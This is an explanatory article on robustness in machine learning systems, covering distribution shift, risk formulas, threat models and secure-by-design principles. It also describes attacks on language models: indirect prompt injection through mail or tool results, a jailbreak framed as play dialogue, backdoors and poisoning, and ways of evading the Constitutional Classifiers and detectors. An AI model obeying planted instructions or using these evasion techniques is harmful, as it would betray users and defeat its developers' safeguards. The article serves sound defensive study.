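# Designing Robustness into Machine Learning Systems: Data, Architecture, Monitoring and Testing

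## What robustness is and what it means to design it in

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules its developers write. To build a model that tells an infected lung from a healthy one, developers choose a function with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure tunes those numbers until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Robustness is the ability of such a model, or of the system around it, to keep performing acceptably when its inputs differ from the training data, whether by chance or because an adversary chose them.

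The meaning of "robustness" varies between sources. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, uses the word in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning to mean the ability to withstand threats to security and privacy, and leaves ordinary inaccuracy out of scope. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) includes sensor noise and bad weather as well as attackers, and ties robustness to "specified changes" in the input. No model holds up under every change, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies which changes it covers.

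### An email assistant and a hospital classifier

Two invented systems show the two halves of the subject, attack and accident.

The email assistant is a language model connected to one user's inbox and calendar. A language model produces text by continuing the text it receives. When the user types a request such as "find an hour with the accountant next week", the assistant can search and read mail, read the calendar, add entries to it, and send mail in the user's name. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the inbox all reach the model as text, and anyone who knows the user's address can add to the inbox. An attacker wants the assistant to forward private mail, such as a bank's password-reset message, to an outside address. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) analyses a personal agent that has much the same powers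 and can also make payments.

The hospital classifier takes a chest X-ray and returns a probability of pneumonia. Its developers trained and tested it on separate sets of images from one hospital, with good results. New sites now want to use it, but their scanners come from another manufacturer, their patients are older, and their technicians crop the images differently. The danger is that, even without an attacker, the classifier will miss more cases and no one will notice for months.

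### Why a good test result can mislead

Developers normally set aside part of their data before training, train the model on the rest, and then measure its accuracy on the held-out part. This catches a model that has only memorised its examples. It relies on the assumption that training examples, test examples and future inputs are all independent draws from one distribution, meaning one fixed pattern of how often each kind of case turns up. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, observed that the designers of almost all learning algorithms built in this assumption, and that it works well for tasks such as translation or Go. According to *Robustness quantification* (2025), practitioners tend to ignore distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data in use, by tacitly assuming that both have the same distribution.

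Held-out accuracy measures generalisation, which is how well a model trained on a finite sample performs on new cases of the same kind. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from robustness, which also requires acceptable error when real-world data is distributed differently from the laboratory data.

The departure causes errors because training favours any pattern that predicts the answer, even one that holds only locally. Suppose the first hospital uses a portable scanner for its sickest patients, and that scanner prints a small mark in the corner of each image, so the mark predicts pneumonia. A classifier that relies on the mark will score well on held-out images from the same hospital and badly at a site whose scanners print nothing. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from language.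 In a collection of sentence pairs written by crowd workers, words like "never" tend to appear in pairs labelled "contradiction", so a model can do well on average by looking for those words and still fail on contradictions that lack them.

A standard classifier also has no option to abstain, so it assigns every input to one of its classes. Papernot imagines an insurer's model that sorts medical records into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, or low risk. The model would still assign a near-sighted patient's record to one of these three classes, even if training had recovered the underlying distribution perfectly.

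The cause can also lie within the system. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes in the population from faults in the pipeline that prepares a model's inputs, and point out that either can cause the same visible shift. If X-rays from a new site look darker, the scanner may differ, or a conversion program may have written the wrong brightness scale. Correct labels often arrive late or never, so the hospital may have only the shifted images and no direct measure of how the shift has affected accuracy.

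An adversary makes failures more likely by searching for them. Papernot adapts an economist's maxim to describe this: "when a model becomes a target, it starts to be vulnerable." A random draw may almost never produce the one image in a million that fools the classifier, but an adversary will look for it.

### Three measures of risk

Three formulas express these concerns. In each, x is an input, y is the correct answer and f(x) is the model's output. The loss measures how bad the output is. In the simplest version, it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. E is the average over cases drawn from a distribution.

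Average risk is

E[loss(f(x), y)]

or the loss to expect on a typical case. Ordinary training tries to make this small by minimising the average loss over the training examples. The weakness lies in the averaging: as *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) notes, a model with low average risk may still do arbitrarily badly on any particular input.

Adversarial risk is

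E[max over allowed changes d of loss(f(x + d), y)]

Adversarial risk is the average, over all inputs, of the worst loss that any allowed change to the input can cause. The calculation assumes a strong adversary who picks the change after seeing both the model and the input, as *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) stresses. It also keeps the answer y fixed, so the allowed changes must be small enough to leave the correct answer the same. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) turned this formula into a training method in which an inner search finds the most harmful change to each example and an outer step adjusts the model to lower the resulting loss. The method's first step is to specify the attacks that the model should resist, and any guarantee covers only those attacks.

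For large neural networks, it is usually impossible to try every change, so in practice an algorithm searches for a bad one. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes the result as a lower bound on the true maximum, so a weak search makes a model look safer than it is. Treating the change as a term d added to the input also works better for images than for email. In an image, d can be a small adjustment to each pixel, but the change to an email might be an extra paragraph in any wording, and no obvious measure of size separates the allowed paragraphs from the rest. Papernot complained that researchers' focus on images had led them to define adversaries in terms that make sense only for images.

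Worst-case risk over a set of distributions is

max over distributions Q in the set of E[loss(f(x), y)], with x and y drawn from Q

To measure worst-case robustness, one chooses a set of populations that the model might plausibly be used on, calculates the average loss in each, and reports the highest. The result depends on which populations are in the set. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a very broad set guards against many shifts but can produce an overly pessimistic model, tuned to populations that will never occur. Their set consists of all mixtures of known groups in the training data. A mixture's average loss can't exceed that of its worst group, so one only needs to find the group with the highest loss.

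The three risks can differ widely for the same model. In a made-up example, the hospital classifier is tested on 600 images, 500 from a large site and 100 from a small one, and gets 10 wrong at the large site and 20 at the small one. Average risk is 30 in 600, or 5%. Worst-case risk over all mixtures of the two sites is 20%, the error rate at the small site. If allowed changes to the pixels could flip 180 of the 570 correct answers, adversarial risk is 210 in 600, or 35%.

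The last two measures are closely related. If the set of distributions contains everything reachable by moving each input a short distance, its worst member is the one in which every input has moved to its most harmful nearby point, which is the change an adversary makes. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) calls adversarial training a special case of worst-case optimisation over distributions in roughly this sense.

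### Five kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. NIST mentions stop signs altered so that a vision model misclassifies them as speed-limit signs. The formula for adversarial risk describes this kind of attack.

All three formulas apply to a model f that has already been trained, but some attackers act before then. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. For example, a spammer can poison a mail provider's next spam filter by opening a hundred accounts and marking his own advertisements "not spam".

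A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, learned in training, that a chosen trigger sets off. In NIST's illustration, the trigger is a square of white pixels, and the model returns the attacker's chosen label for any picture that contains it. An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning the training data, and a supplier can install one by tampering with a model before selling it. The trigger has to be rare in normal use for the attack to work, so ordinary held-out data will almost certainly not contain it.

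Language models brought two more kinds of attack. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that a model reads, and the model follows them. Zhang and colleagues describe a travel agent program that queries a flight-search tool. An attacker who has compromised the tool adds a note to its results telling the program to authorise a $500 payment to the attacker's account. They compare this weakness to an older one in computing, where machines keep programs and data in the same memory and an attacker can pass one off as the other. NIST defines prompt injection more broadly, to include injection by the user. It calls attacks like the planted note, or a hostile message in the email assistant's inbox, indirect prompt injection.

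A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user who is refused instructions for making a poison might get them by asking for the same instructions as dialogue in a play. The user is the attacker here but the victim in the inbox case, and a defence against one attack may not stop the other.

### What counts as designed in

A safeguard is designed in to the extent that its builders decided on it before they trained or deployed the model, other parts of the system rely on it, and removing it would require rebuilding something. A late fix is a safeguard that someone adds to a model or system built without it.

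The team building the email assistant could plan from the start for a filter that looks for text resembling commands. The filter would convert each message into a record containing the sender, any proposed meeting times, and a body marked "untrusted", so the language model would never receive raw mail. The calendar code would take times only from that record, and the sending code would reject any recipient whose address came from an untrusted body. The assistant would stop working without the filter because these components depend on its output.

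In the other version, the company launches without a filter. An attacker gets hold of a password-reset message, and the following week engineers insert a filter between the mail server and the model. It drops suspicious messages and passes the rest along unchanged. No other component has changed, and one setting turns the filter off, which a manager may well do after a few complaints about lost invoices. The two filters could use the same detection code and catch the same messages, but the systems around them differ.

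Most real safeguards are only partly designed in. If the team planned a filter before launch but nothing else uses its output, the filter passes only the test of timing. The emergency filter can become more designed in if engineers later rewrite the calendar and sending code around it, because other parts then rely on it and it becomes hard to remove. For the hospital classifier, a decision to train on images from several hospitals passes the test of timing and is hard to reverse without retraining. It is less clear whether anything relies on that decision, unless the hospital also based its procedure for calling in a radiologist on it.

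These tests identify where a safeguard sits but don't measure how well it works. A filter that misses half of all attacks can pass them all, and may then be worse than a late fix of the same quality, because the people who built the other parts left out their own checks. Being hard to remove is also a disadvantage when a safeguard turns out to be wrong.

### The security principles of 1975

The idea comes from security engineering, where "secure by design" means building protection into the architecture from the outset. Its classic statement is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which sets out eight design principles for computers that many people share. The paper mentions a dispute over whether systems built without protection and modified later should count as protected, since sceptics doubted that anyone could change the fundamental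 decisions afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles because no one knew how to build a system without flaws. They meant them as warnings, so a design that breaks one calls for a careful second look. Four of the eight have especially direct counterparts in machine learning.

Least privilege means giving every program and user only the powers the job needs. To find a free hour, the email assistant needs to read the calendar and perhaps one email thread, but it doesn't need to write to strangers. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent typically has access to all its tools whatever the task. The reason is partly technical, since an administrator can list what a conventional program needs because it does one thing, whereas a language model can do many things and its needs change with each request. Zhang and colleagues propose creating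 a new agent for every task, giving it only the data for that task, and deleting it afterwards. Privilege is harder to define for models without tools. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) treats it as the ability to infer a particular attribute from a model's internal representation of the data, so a least-privilege X-ray model would encode signs of pneumonia and nothing that revealed, for instance, the patient's sex.

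A system with fail-safe defaults refuses unless it finds a reason to permit. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, so somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, possibly for years. Papernot suggests that a classifier withhold its prediction when its confidence is low; the hospital would send such an image to a radiologist. For models that keep learning in use, he suggests training a candidate on each new batch of data, comparing it with the current model on held-out cases, and discarding both candidate and batch if performance has changed too much. He acknowledges that neither method is foolproof, since an attacker can work out the confidence threshold or introduce changes gradually. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) tried Saltzer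 and Schroeder's 1975 list of principles on two privacy-preserving training methods and found fail-safe defaults difficult to apply.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, not only the first. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval. For the email assistant, this means checking every message it sends, including the tenth to the same address. Papernot extends the principle to data, since a developer who cannot verify where training examples came from leaves the system open to poisoning. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) places the check between the model and its tools, in a reference monitor, a component that examines every request, that no one can bypass or tamper with, and that is small enough to verify.

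That last condition is economy of mechanism, the rule that a protective design should be as simple and small as possible. Ordinary use does not reveal holes in a protection mechanism, because ordinary users do not try improper routes, so someone has to look for the holes by reading the design line by line. No one can read a neural network that way. Papernot conceded that the principle is often difficult to follow in machine learning, where the weakness lies in the training objective itself and fixing it may require changing the method of learning. The principle is easier to follow in the software around the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* describes choosing a small rule-based policy engine over a second model acting as judge as a direct application of it. For example, an engineer can read every line of a twenty-line rule that stops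 the email assistant from writing to any address its user has not approved.

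## Why late fixes tend to fail, and when they work

Engineers can build the emergency filter in front of the email assistant in days, without changing the model. Late fixes of this sort tend to fail for four reasons. Attackers can learn to fool the added part and the model together. Further training can hide an unwanted ability without removing it. Changing one part of a learning system disturbs other parts. And by the time engineers attempt a repair, some of the information they need no longer exists. Experiments support the first two reasons, while the last two rest more on engineers' experience.

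### Fooling the detector along with the model

By 2017 researchers had mostly failed to make neural networks (models built from layers of adjustable numbers) classify adversarial examples correctly, so several groups tried instead to detect and reject such examples. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and found that an attacker who knew how the detectors worked could defeat all ten.

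One detector was a separate network, trained to tell natural images from altered ones. On the digits it caught 98% of adversarial examples when the attacker didn't know it was there. Carlini and Wagner then merged classifier and detector into a single function. Let Z_i(x) be the classifier's score for class i, and let D(x) be the detector's score, which is positive when the detector judges the image altered. The merged function keeps the classifier's scores and adds one for a new class, "altered":

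score for "altered" = (D(x) + 1) × (the largest Z_i(x))

"Altered" gets the highest score if D(x) is above zero, and one of the ordinary classes does if D(x) is below zero. The two networks are now, in effect, one classifier with an extra class. A standard attack program, which changes the pixels step by step towards the class the attacker wants, fooled both networks at once in every attempt. The average change to the image, measured as Euclidean distance, only had to increase from 2.05 to 2.31.

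Keeping the detector secret helped little. Carlini and Wagner trained a copy of a very similar detector on different data and attacked the copy, and 98% of the resulting images also fooled the original.

Detectors that were neural networks did worst. The best detector switched off random parts of the classifier, ran it many times and checked whether the answers agreed. It still caught 60% of examples from the first attack tailored to it. Carlini and Wagner then searched for images that would each fool many random versions of the classifier, and succeeded 98% of the time. The changes to the photographs had to be about five times larger, but they were still too small to see.

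These are old results on small images, and the attackers could compute exactly how each pixel affected the scores. But the pattern still held in 2025, when adaptive attackers got past most of the twelve language model defences in a test described in a later section.

### What further training leaves behind

Another common repair is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little more on a smaller set of examples, such as refusals. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied what this changes inside a model. They trained small models to count letters, almost always the letter a, and then fine-tuned them to count b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could find the answer by counting the a's and adding one. The models learned something close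 to this shortcut. When the fine-tuning used small steps, deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought back the old skill and damaged the new one. Jain and colleagues call such a thin addition a "wrapper". Larger steps sometimes did more harm to the old skill, so fine-tuning doesn't always produce a wrapper.

They also fine-tuned models that write simple stories to stop using plot twists, then briefly trained them to use twists again. Before this retraining, one of these models used twists in 12% of its stories, as did a comparison model whose original training data had contained no twists. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model used them in 56% of its stories and the comparison model in 31%. The fine-tuned model regained the ability faster than the comparison model learned it, as one would expect if fine-tuning had never removed it.

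Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found a related weakness in the safety training of real chat models. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If x is a harmful request and h is a harmful answer whose first token is h1, then

P(h given x) = P(h1 given x) × P(the rest of h given x and h1)

Safety training can reduce the whole product to zero by lowering only the first factor. The second factor may stay close to 1, and it alone determines the outcome if an attacker supplies h1.

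Safety training changed the output probabilities of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, mostly at the first few tokens of an answer. Without that training, the model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 test instructions, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they instead wrote the first five tokens of a harmful answer for the chat model, it continued with harmful content in 42% of cases. Fine-tuning the chat model on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps.

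Yet the same paper reports a late fix that worked fairly well. Qi and colleagues trained the finished chat model further on harmful answers that break off into a refusal. Attacks that supply the opening tokens of an answer then succeeded only 3% to 5% of the time, and the quality of ordinary answers fell slightly. Harmful fine-tuning could still undo the safety training. Penalizing changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning kept that attack's success rate to 4.6%, but this only helps when the model's provider runs the fine-tuning.

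Later work also suggests that shallowness comes from the training recipe and isn't a fixed property of language models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100 of an answer, averaged over three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a method that uses what the model has already learned. Partway through an answer, the system inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reads the model's internal state there, where signs of harmful content are much clearer than in the answer's own tokens. None of this removes the underlying knowledge, though filtering the training data or starting safety training earlier might. A later section covers both.

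### Entangled parts

A repair can also succeed at its own task and break something else. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers, summarizes this problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns how much weight to give each input based on all the others, so a shift in one input can alter the best weight for every other one. For example, if a measuring device reads too high, a model trained on its readings will have adapted to the error, and its predictions will get worse when someone recalibrates the device.

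Patching a model's output can make the model harder to improve later. Suppose the pneumonia classifier does badly at a second hospital, and the team trains a small model to correct its output. For a third hospital, they add another correction on top of that one. Improving the original classifier may now make results worse at both hospitals, because the corrections were trained on its old mistakes. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock. They also warn about programs that use a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners. For example, the hospital's bed-planning software might use the pneumonia scores, and the team might not find out until they recalibrated the classifier and disrupted the ward schedule.

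Their paper draws on experience and doesn't measure how often these things happen. Qi and colleagues took some measurements by fine-tuning chat models on harmless tasks and then checking their safety. The Llama model complied with 1.5% of harmful instructions before fine-tuning, 23.4% after training on summaries of conversations, and 3.3% after training on maths problems. The rate for Google's Gemma model hardly changed on either task. Because the side effects vary by model and task, a team has to test for them after every repair.

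### Records that nobody kept

Sculley and colleagues' illustrations of ordinary mishaps include one input that was logged wrongly for four days in September and another that doesn't exist in any data from before October 7. Engineers can work around such gaps, but they can't go back and record the missing values.

The hospital's archive might not record which scanner took each image. If it holds only images and diagnoses, nobody can calculate each scanner's error rate or group the data by scanner for training methods that protect the worst-served group. A radiologist can reread an old X-ray to recover some labels, but a laboratory test to confirm the pneumonia had to be done while the patient was ill.

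Provenance, the record of where data came from and what was done to it, matters most after a poisoning attack. If a mail provider discovers that a spammer used a hundred accounts to label spam as "not spam", it can remove those labels as long as it recorded which account supplied each one. Otherwise it has to discard all the data from the period of the attack or keep training on data it knows is poisoned.

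### The cost of delay

Advocates of early design often also argue that a defect costs more to fix the later someone finds it. The usual source for this claim is the software engineer Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, which used data from large projects at IBM, Bell Labs and other companies. In one common version of his figures, a mistake in the requirements that costs 1 unit to fix straight away costs 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. He found that the cost rose much less steeply in small projects.

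*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced the claim through the literature and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine supporting sources, but only Boehm's book was based on real project data, and several of the others were fictitious examples.

Menzies and colleagues examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. For each task, they divided the time spent by the number of defects fixed, then compared the results across phases of development. Late fixes did not take consistently or substantially longer than early ones. They suggest that late fixes did take longer in the age of punch cards, but that interactive programming and better tools may have weakened the effect.

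Their study covers only defects that teams fixed before delivery. Its teams typically had six or seven members, so its projects resemble Boehm's small projects more than his large ones. All the teams used the same development method, which included regular reviews and came from the institute that employed two of the researchers. The result undermines the claim as a general law but doesn't show what happens on very large projects or after release. Engineers at Toshiba and IBM have reported ratios above 100 to 1 for defects fixed after delivery on large projects, but without data that anyone can check.

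Neither Boehm nor Menzies and colleagues studied repair by retraining, where costs probably rise in a different pattern. In the earlier example of the conversion program that writes the wrong brightness scale, a team that notices the error before training only has to correct a line of code and convert the images again. If it notices afterwards, it also has to retrain the model and, because of entanglement, test it again at every site. Noticing twelve months after training rather than one adds little to the cost of the repair, although more diagnoses are missed in the meantime. The repair cost should therefore jump once training has started and stay fairly flat after that. Retraining a large language model can be so expensive that its developer fine-tunes it instead, which may leave the problem in the weights.

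### Classifiers around a finished model

The best argument for late fixes is that nobody can foresee every attack, so it helps to have a safeguard that developers can replace without changing the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has tested this idea at some scale. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put classifiers around a finished model to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on most questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

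The training starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed (explaining high-school chemistry) and what isn't (acquiring restricted chemicals). A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each category. Other steps translate and rephrase them, wrap them in known jailbreaks, and add harmless text so that the classifiers don't learn to block everything. One classifier reads the user's input. Another scores the answer at every token and can stop it before it finishes. If the threat changes, the developers edit the list and generate new data.

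Sharma and colleagues then offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak against a prototype. About 183 of the 405 people they invited took part actively, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, safety training alone lowered attack success from about 16% to 14%, and the two classifiers brought it down to 0.5%.

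But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which no company could accept. A later version, trained to block chemical-weapons questions, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computation. It cut jailbreak success from 86% to under 5%, though only automated attacks were measured, because the human attackers never tried this version. The contest also exposed a risk of adding an outside component. A fault in the connecting software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

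Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 2025 design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found ways to get past it. Attackers scattered a harmful question across pieces of code and had the model reassemble it, or told the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the question. They found four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours' work each.

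The next design therefore used one "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the question. It was more robust but cost more to run, so the team put a cheap classifier in front to decide which exchanges needed a closer look. In the final version this first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers the guarded model computes anyway while it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues report these results, where a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets at least half the detail of an unguarded model on more than five of eight questions:

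| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is the reduction in computation. The evidence on robustness is encouraging but weak, because testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and the 2025 design's rate would have produced only between three and four. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the target questions and rewards changed between tests. No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. The bounty hunters hadn't found one for the two-stage system either, but outside experts with automated tools later did. A proof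 about finite sets of guardrails, discussed in the section on monitoring, is another reason to doubt that better classifiers can stop every jailbreak.

These classifiers held up much better than the detectors of 2017 partly because the attackers had less to work with. They could send queries and knew the general design, but they couldn't compute which change to a prompt would lower the classifier's score. Their task was also harder. One wrong label was enough to defeat an image classifier, whereas a universal jailbreak has to get detailed answers to many questions past a classifier that reads those answers. Disguising a prompt can also make the model's answers worse. Two of the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues examined cut the model's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The 2017 results therefore still stand for an attacker who has full access, and anyone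 who holds a model's weights can run it without the classifiers.

The final system is also less of an add-on than its predecessor, because its probe reads the internal activations of one particular model. Each new Claude model will presumably need a new probe. The probe takes little compute to run, and it shares fewer mistakes with the separate classifier than two separate classifiers share with each other, which is why the combination does better than either alone.

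### The price of deciding early

A safeguard built in from the start may guard against the wrong thing. One of the 2017 detectors relied on a statistical difference between natural and altered digits, which turned out to come from the blank borders of the digit images. It worked on that dataset but was useless on photographs. A team that had designed a whole system around it would have been stuck with a safeguard that depended on a quirk of its data. Anthropic's 2025 design was also based on a wrong assumption, that a classifier could judge answers without seeing the questions. Because the classifiers were separate from Claude, the company could replace them without changing the model.

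Early decisions can also remove useful functions that are hard to restore. When the prototype refused 44% of traffic, its developers could move a threshold and rewrite the list of permitted topics. If they had instead removed most chemistry from the training data, a student asking about household chemicals would have got poor answers until the next training run. Similarly, an email assistant designed never to write to unknown addresses is safer, but it can't reply to a new client.

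### What has to come early

Anthropic added its classifiers late, but they depended on earlier choices. The company runs the model itself, so it can place a check between the user and the model and stop an answer before it is complete. Outsiders don't have the weights of the models the company protects this way, so they can't remove the check.

Developers therefore have to make a decision early if reversing it would require information that no longer exists, a new training run, or the recall of something already released. Such decisions include which training data to use, what records to keep about it, and whether to publish a model's weights. They also include the routes by which data enters and leaves the system, because other programs soon come to depend on them. Developers can add a safeguard later if it sits on a route they still control and they can replace it without retraining the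 main model. Most filters and thresholds meet these conditions, provided someone has kept the data to test them with.

The email assistant should send every outgoing message through one piece of code from the first version, even if that code's rules start out crude. The hospital should store the scanner's name with each image from the first day, but it can decide later how low the classifier's confidence must be before a radiologist takes over.

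## Stating the adversaries and shifts before building

Before a team makes its early design choices, it needs to describe what the system will face, and "it must be robust" is too vague. By 2018, nobody had broken a handwritten-digit classifier trained with the method of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, provided that no pixel changed by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) dropped that limit and altered the background pixels freely while leaving the digit easy to read. This attack always succeeded. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, after a median of six tries, and required no knowledge of the model. A team that wanted to catch banned pictures with a classifier trained this way would first have needed to ask how uploaders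 were likely to alter them.

### The fields of a threat model

A threat model describes an attacker and, in practice, needs five fields: goal, knowledge, point of access, budget and number of attempts.

The attacker's goal determines what counts as success. A targeted attack succeeds only if it produces one particular wrong output, while any error is enough for an untargeted attack. The attacker who writes to the email assistant has a targeted goal, since he needs the bank's password-reset message to reach his own address.

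An attacker's knowledge ranges from "white box", where he has the model and its training data, to "black box", where he can only submit inputs and read the answers. A stranger writing to someone else's email assistant doesn't see the answers, but he can probably buy the same product and test attacks on his own inbox, so it is safer to assume he has at least black-box knowledge.

The point-of-access field should record where the attacker can put something in, such as the training data, a model file from a supplier or the inputs, and what he has to leave intact. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match without permission and wants to evade an automated copyright check. The fight has to stay watchable, but he can crop the picture or film a television screen because his viewers don't mind. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone, by contrast, can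 hold anything up to the camera.

An attacker's budget covers money, time, computing power and skill. Statistical malware detectors make mistakes, but companies often use them where attackers gain little by evading them.

### How attempts add up

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of working at least once in a hundred tries. If a filter stops 99% of malicious messages, an attacker is more likely than not to get one through by the 69th message. To hold the risk over a hundred messages to 1%, the filter could let through only about 0.01% of malicious messages.

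In practice, an attacker's attempts are rarely independent. Suppose an assistant always obeys planted instructions for the 1% of users who chose a certain setting, and never for anyone else. A hundred messages to one randomly chosen user have only a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, while one message to each of a hundred random users has about a 63% chance. An attacker who learns from failures will also succeed more often than the formula for independent attempts predicts. The entry for attempts should therefore give the number of attempts per target, the number of targets, and what the attacker sees after each attempt.

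Defenders can influence this number. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, gives rate limits on model access as an example of a suitable control. A social media site can ban an uploader after one offence, but bans are less effective for email, where a new address costs almost nothing. It also matters whether the defender can respond between tries. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and retrain, as the makers of spam filters do. Retraining doesn't help a user whose reset message has already gone, however.

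### Attackers with easier options

The digit experiment was part of a broader complaint by Gilmer and colleagues, who found that well over fifty papers on defences assumed much the same attacker, one who receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly. Many of these papers cited security as their motivation, but Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a convincing example of a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable.

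The usual example in those papers was a stop sign with subtle alterations that fool a self-driving car. An attacker who wants a crash can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no expertise and works in any light. The car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway, because signs blow down. Gilmer and colleagues also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many of the defences they reviewed raised the error rate on ordinary images, which made this attack easier.

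One reply came from inside the paper. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author who had helped to start research on small changes, disagreed that more errors on ordinary test data should count as weaker security. In his view an attacker cares more about whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. He proposed choosing between models according to how often an attacker is likely to be present. If that share is q, the expected error is

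(1 − q) × error without an attack + q × error under attack

The paper reproduces a comparison of image classifiers in which a defended model beat an undefended one only if attackers of the specified kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. Goodfellow defended work on small changes as basic research that may help security later, and his co-authors did not object to studying them for reasons other than security.

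The criticism of the security claims still seems right, and Goodfellow's formula makes it more precise, because a team can't estimate q for an attacker it hasn't described. Some later work on language models comes closer to what Gilmer and colleagues wanted. For example, participants in Anthropic's 2025 jailbreak contest could write whatever they liked, and success depended only on the answers the model gave.

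The same reasoning applies to the hospital classifier. A dishonest clinic that wants to bill for treating pneumonia would find it much easier to submit a sick patient's X-ray under a healthy patient's name than to compute tiny changes to the healthy patient's X-ray. Checking that each X-ray came from the named patient would do more to stop this clinic than training the classifier to resist small changes.

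### Three ways the data can shift

Most of the hospital's troubles will have no attacker behind them, but the team can list them in the same way. Let x be an image and y the correct diagnosis. The probability of meeting the two together factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x) = P(y) × P(x given y)

When the inputs change, which is often called covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y given x) stays the same. New scanners or older patients produce images that were rare in training, but the label probabilities for an image of a given appearance are the same as before. A perfect model would be unaffected, but a real one may have learned P(y given x) badly for the rare images.

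Under label shift, the label frequencies P(y) change but P(x given y) stays the same. For example, pneumonia becomes rarer in summer but looks the same on an X-ray. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of pneumonia cases and 10% of healthy patients. If 30% of patients have pneumonia, it flags 27 of every 100 patients correctly and 7 falsely, so 79% of its flags are correct. If only 5% have pneumonia, it flags 4.5 correctly and 9.5 falsely, so 32% are correct. The model hasn't changed, but a radiologist who trusts its flags as much as before will make more mistakes.

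Concept shift occurs when P(y given x), the relation between input and label, changes for some reason other than label frequencies. If the hospital adopts a guideline that counts fainter shadows as pneumonia, the correct label for some images changes. The images themselves look the same, so only new diagnoses can reveal the shift.

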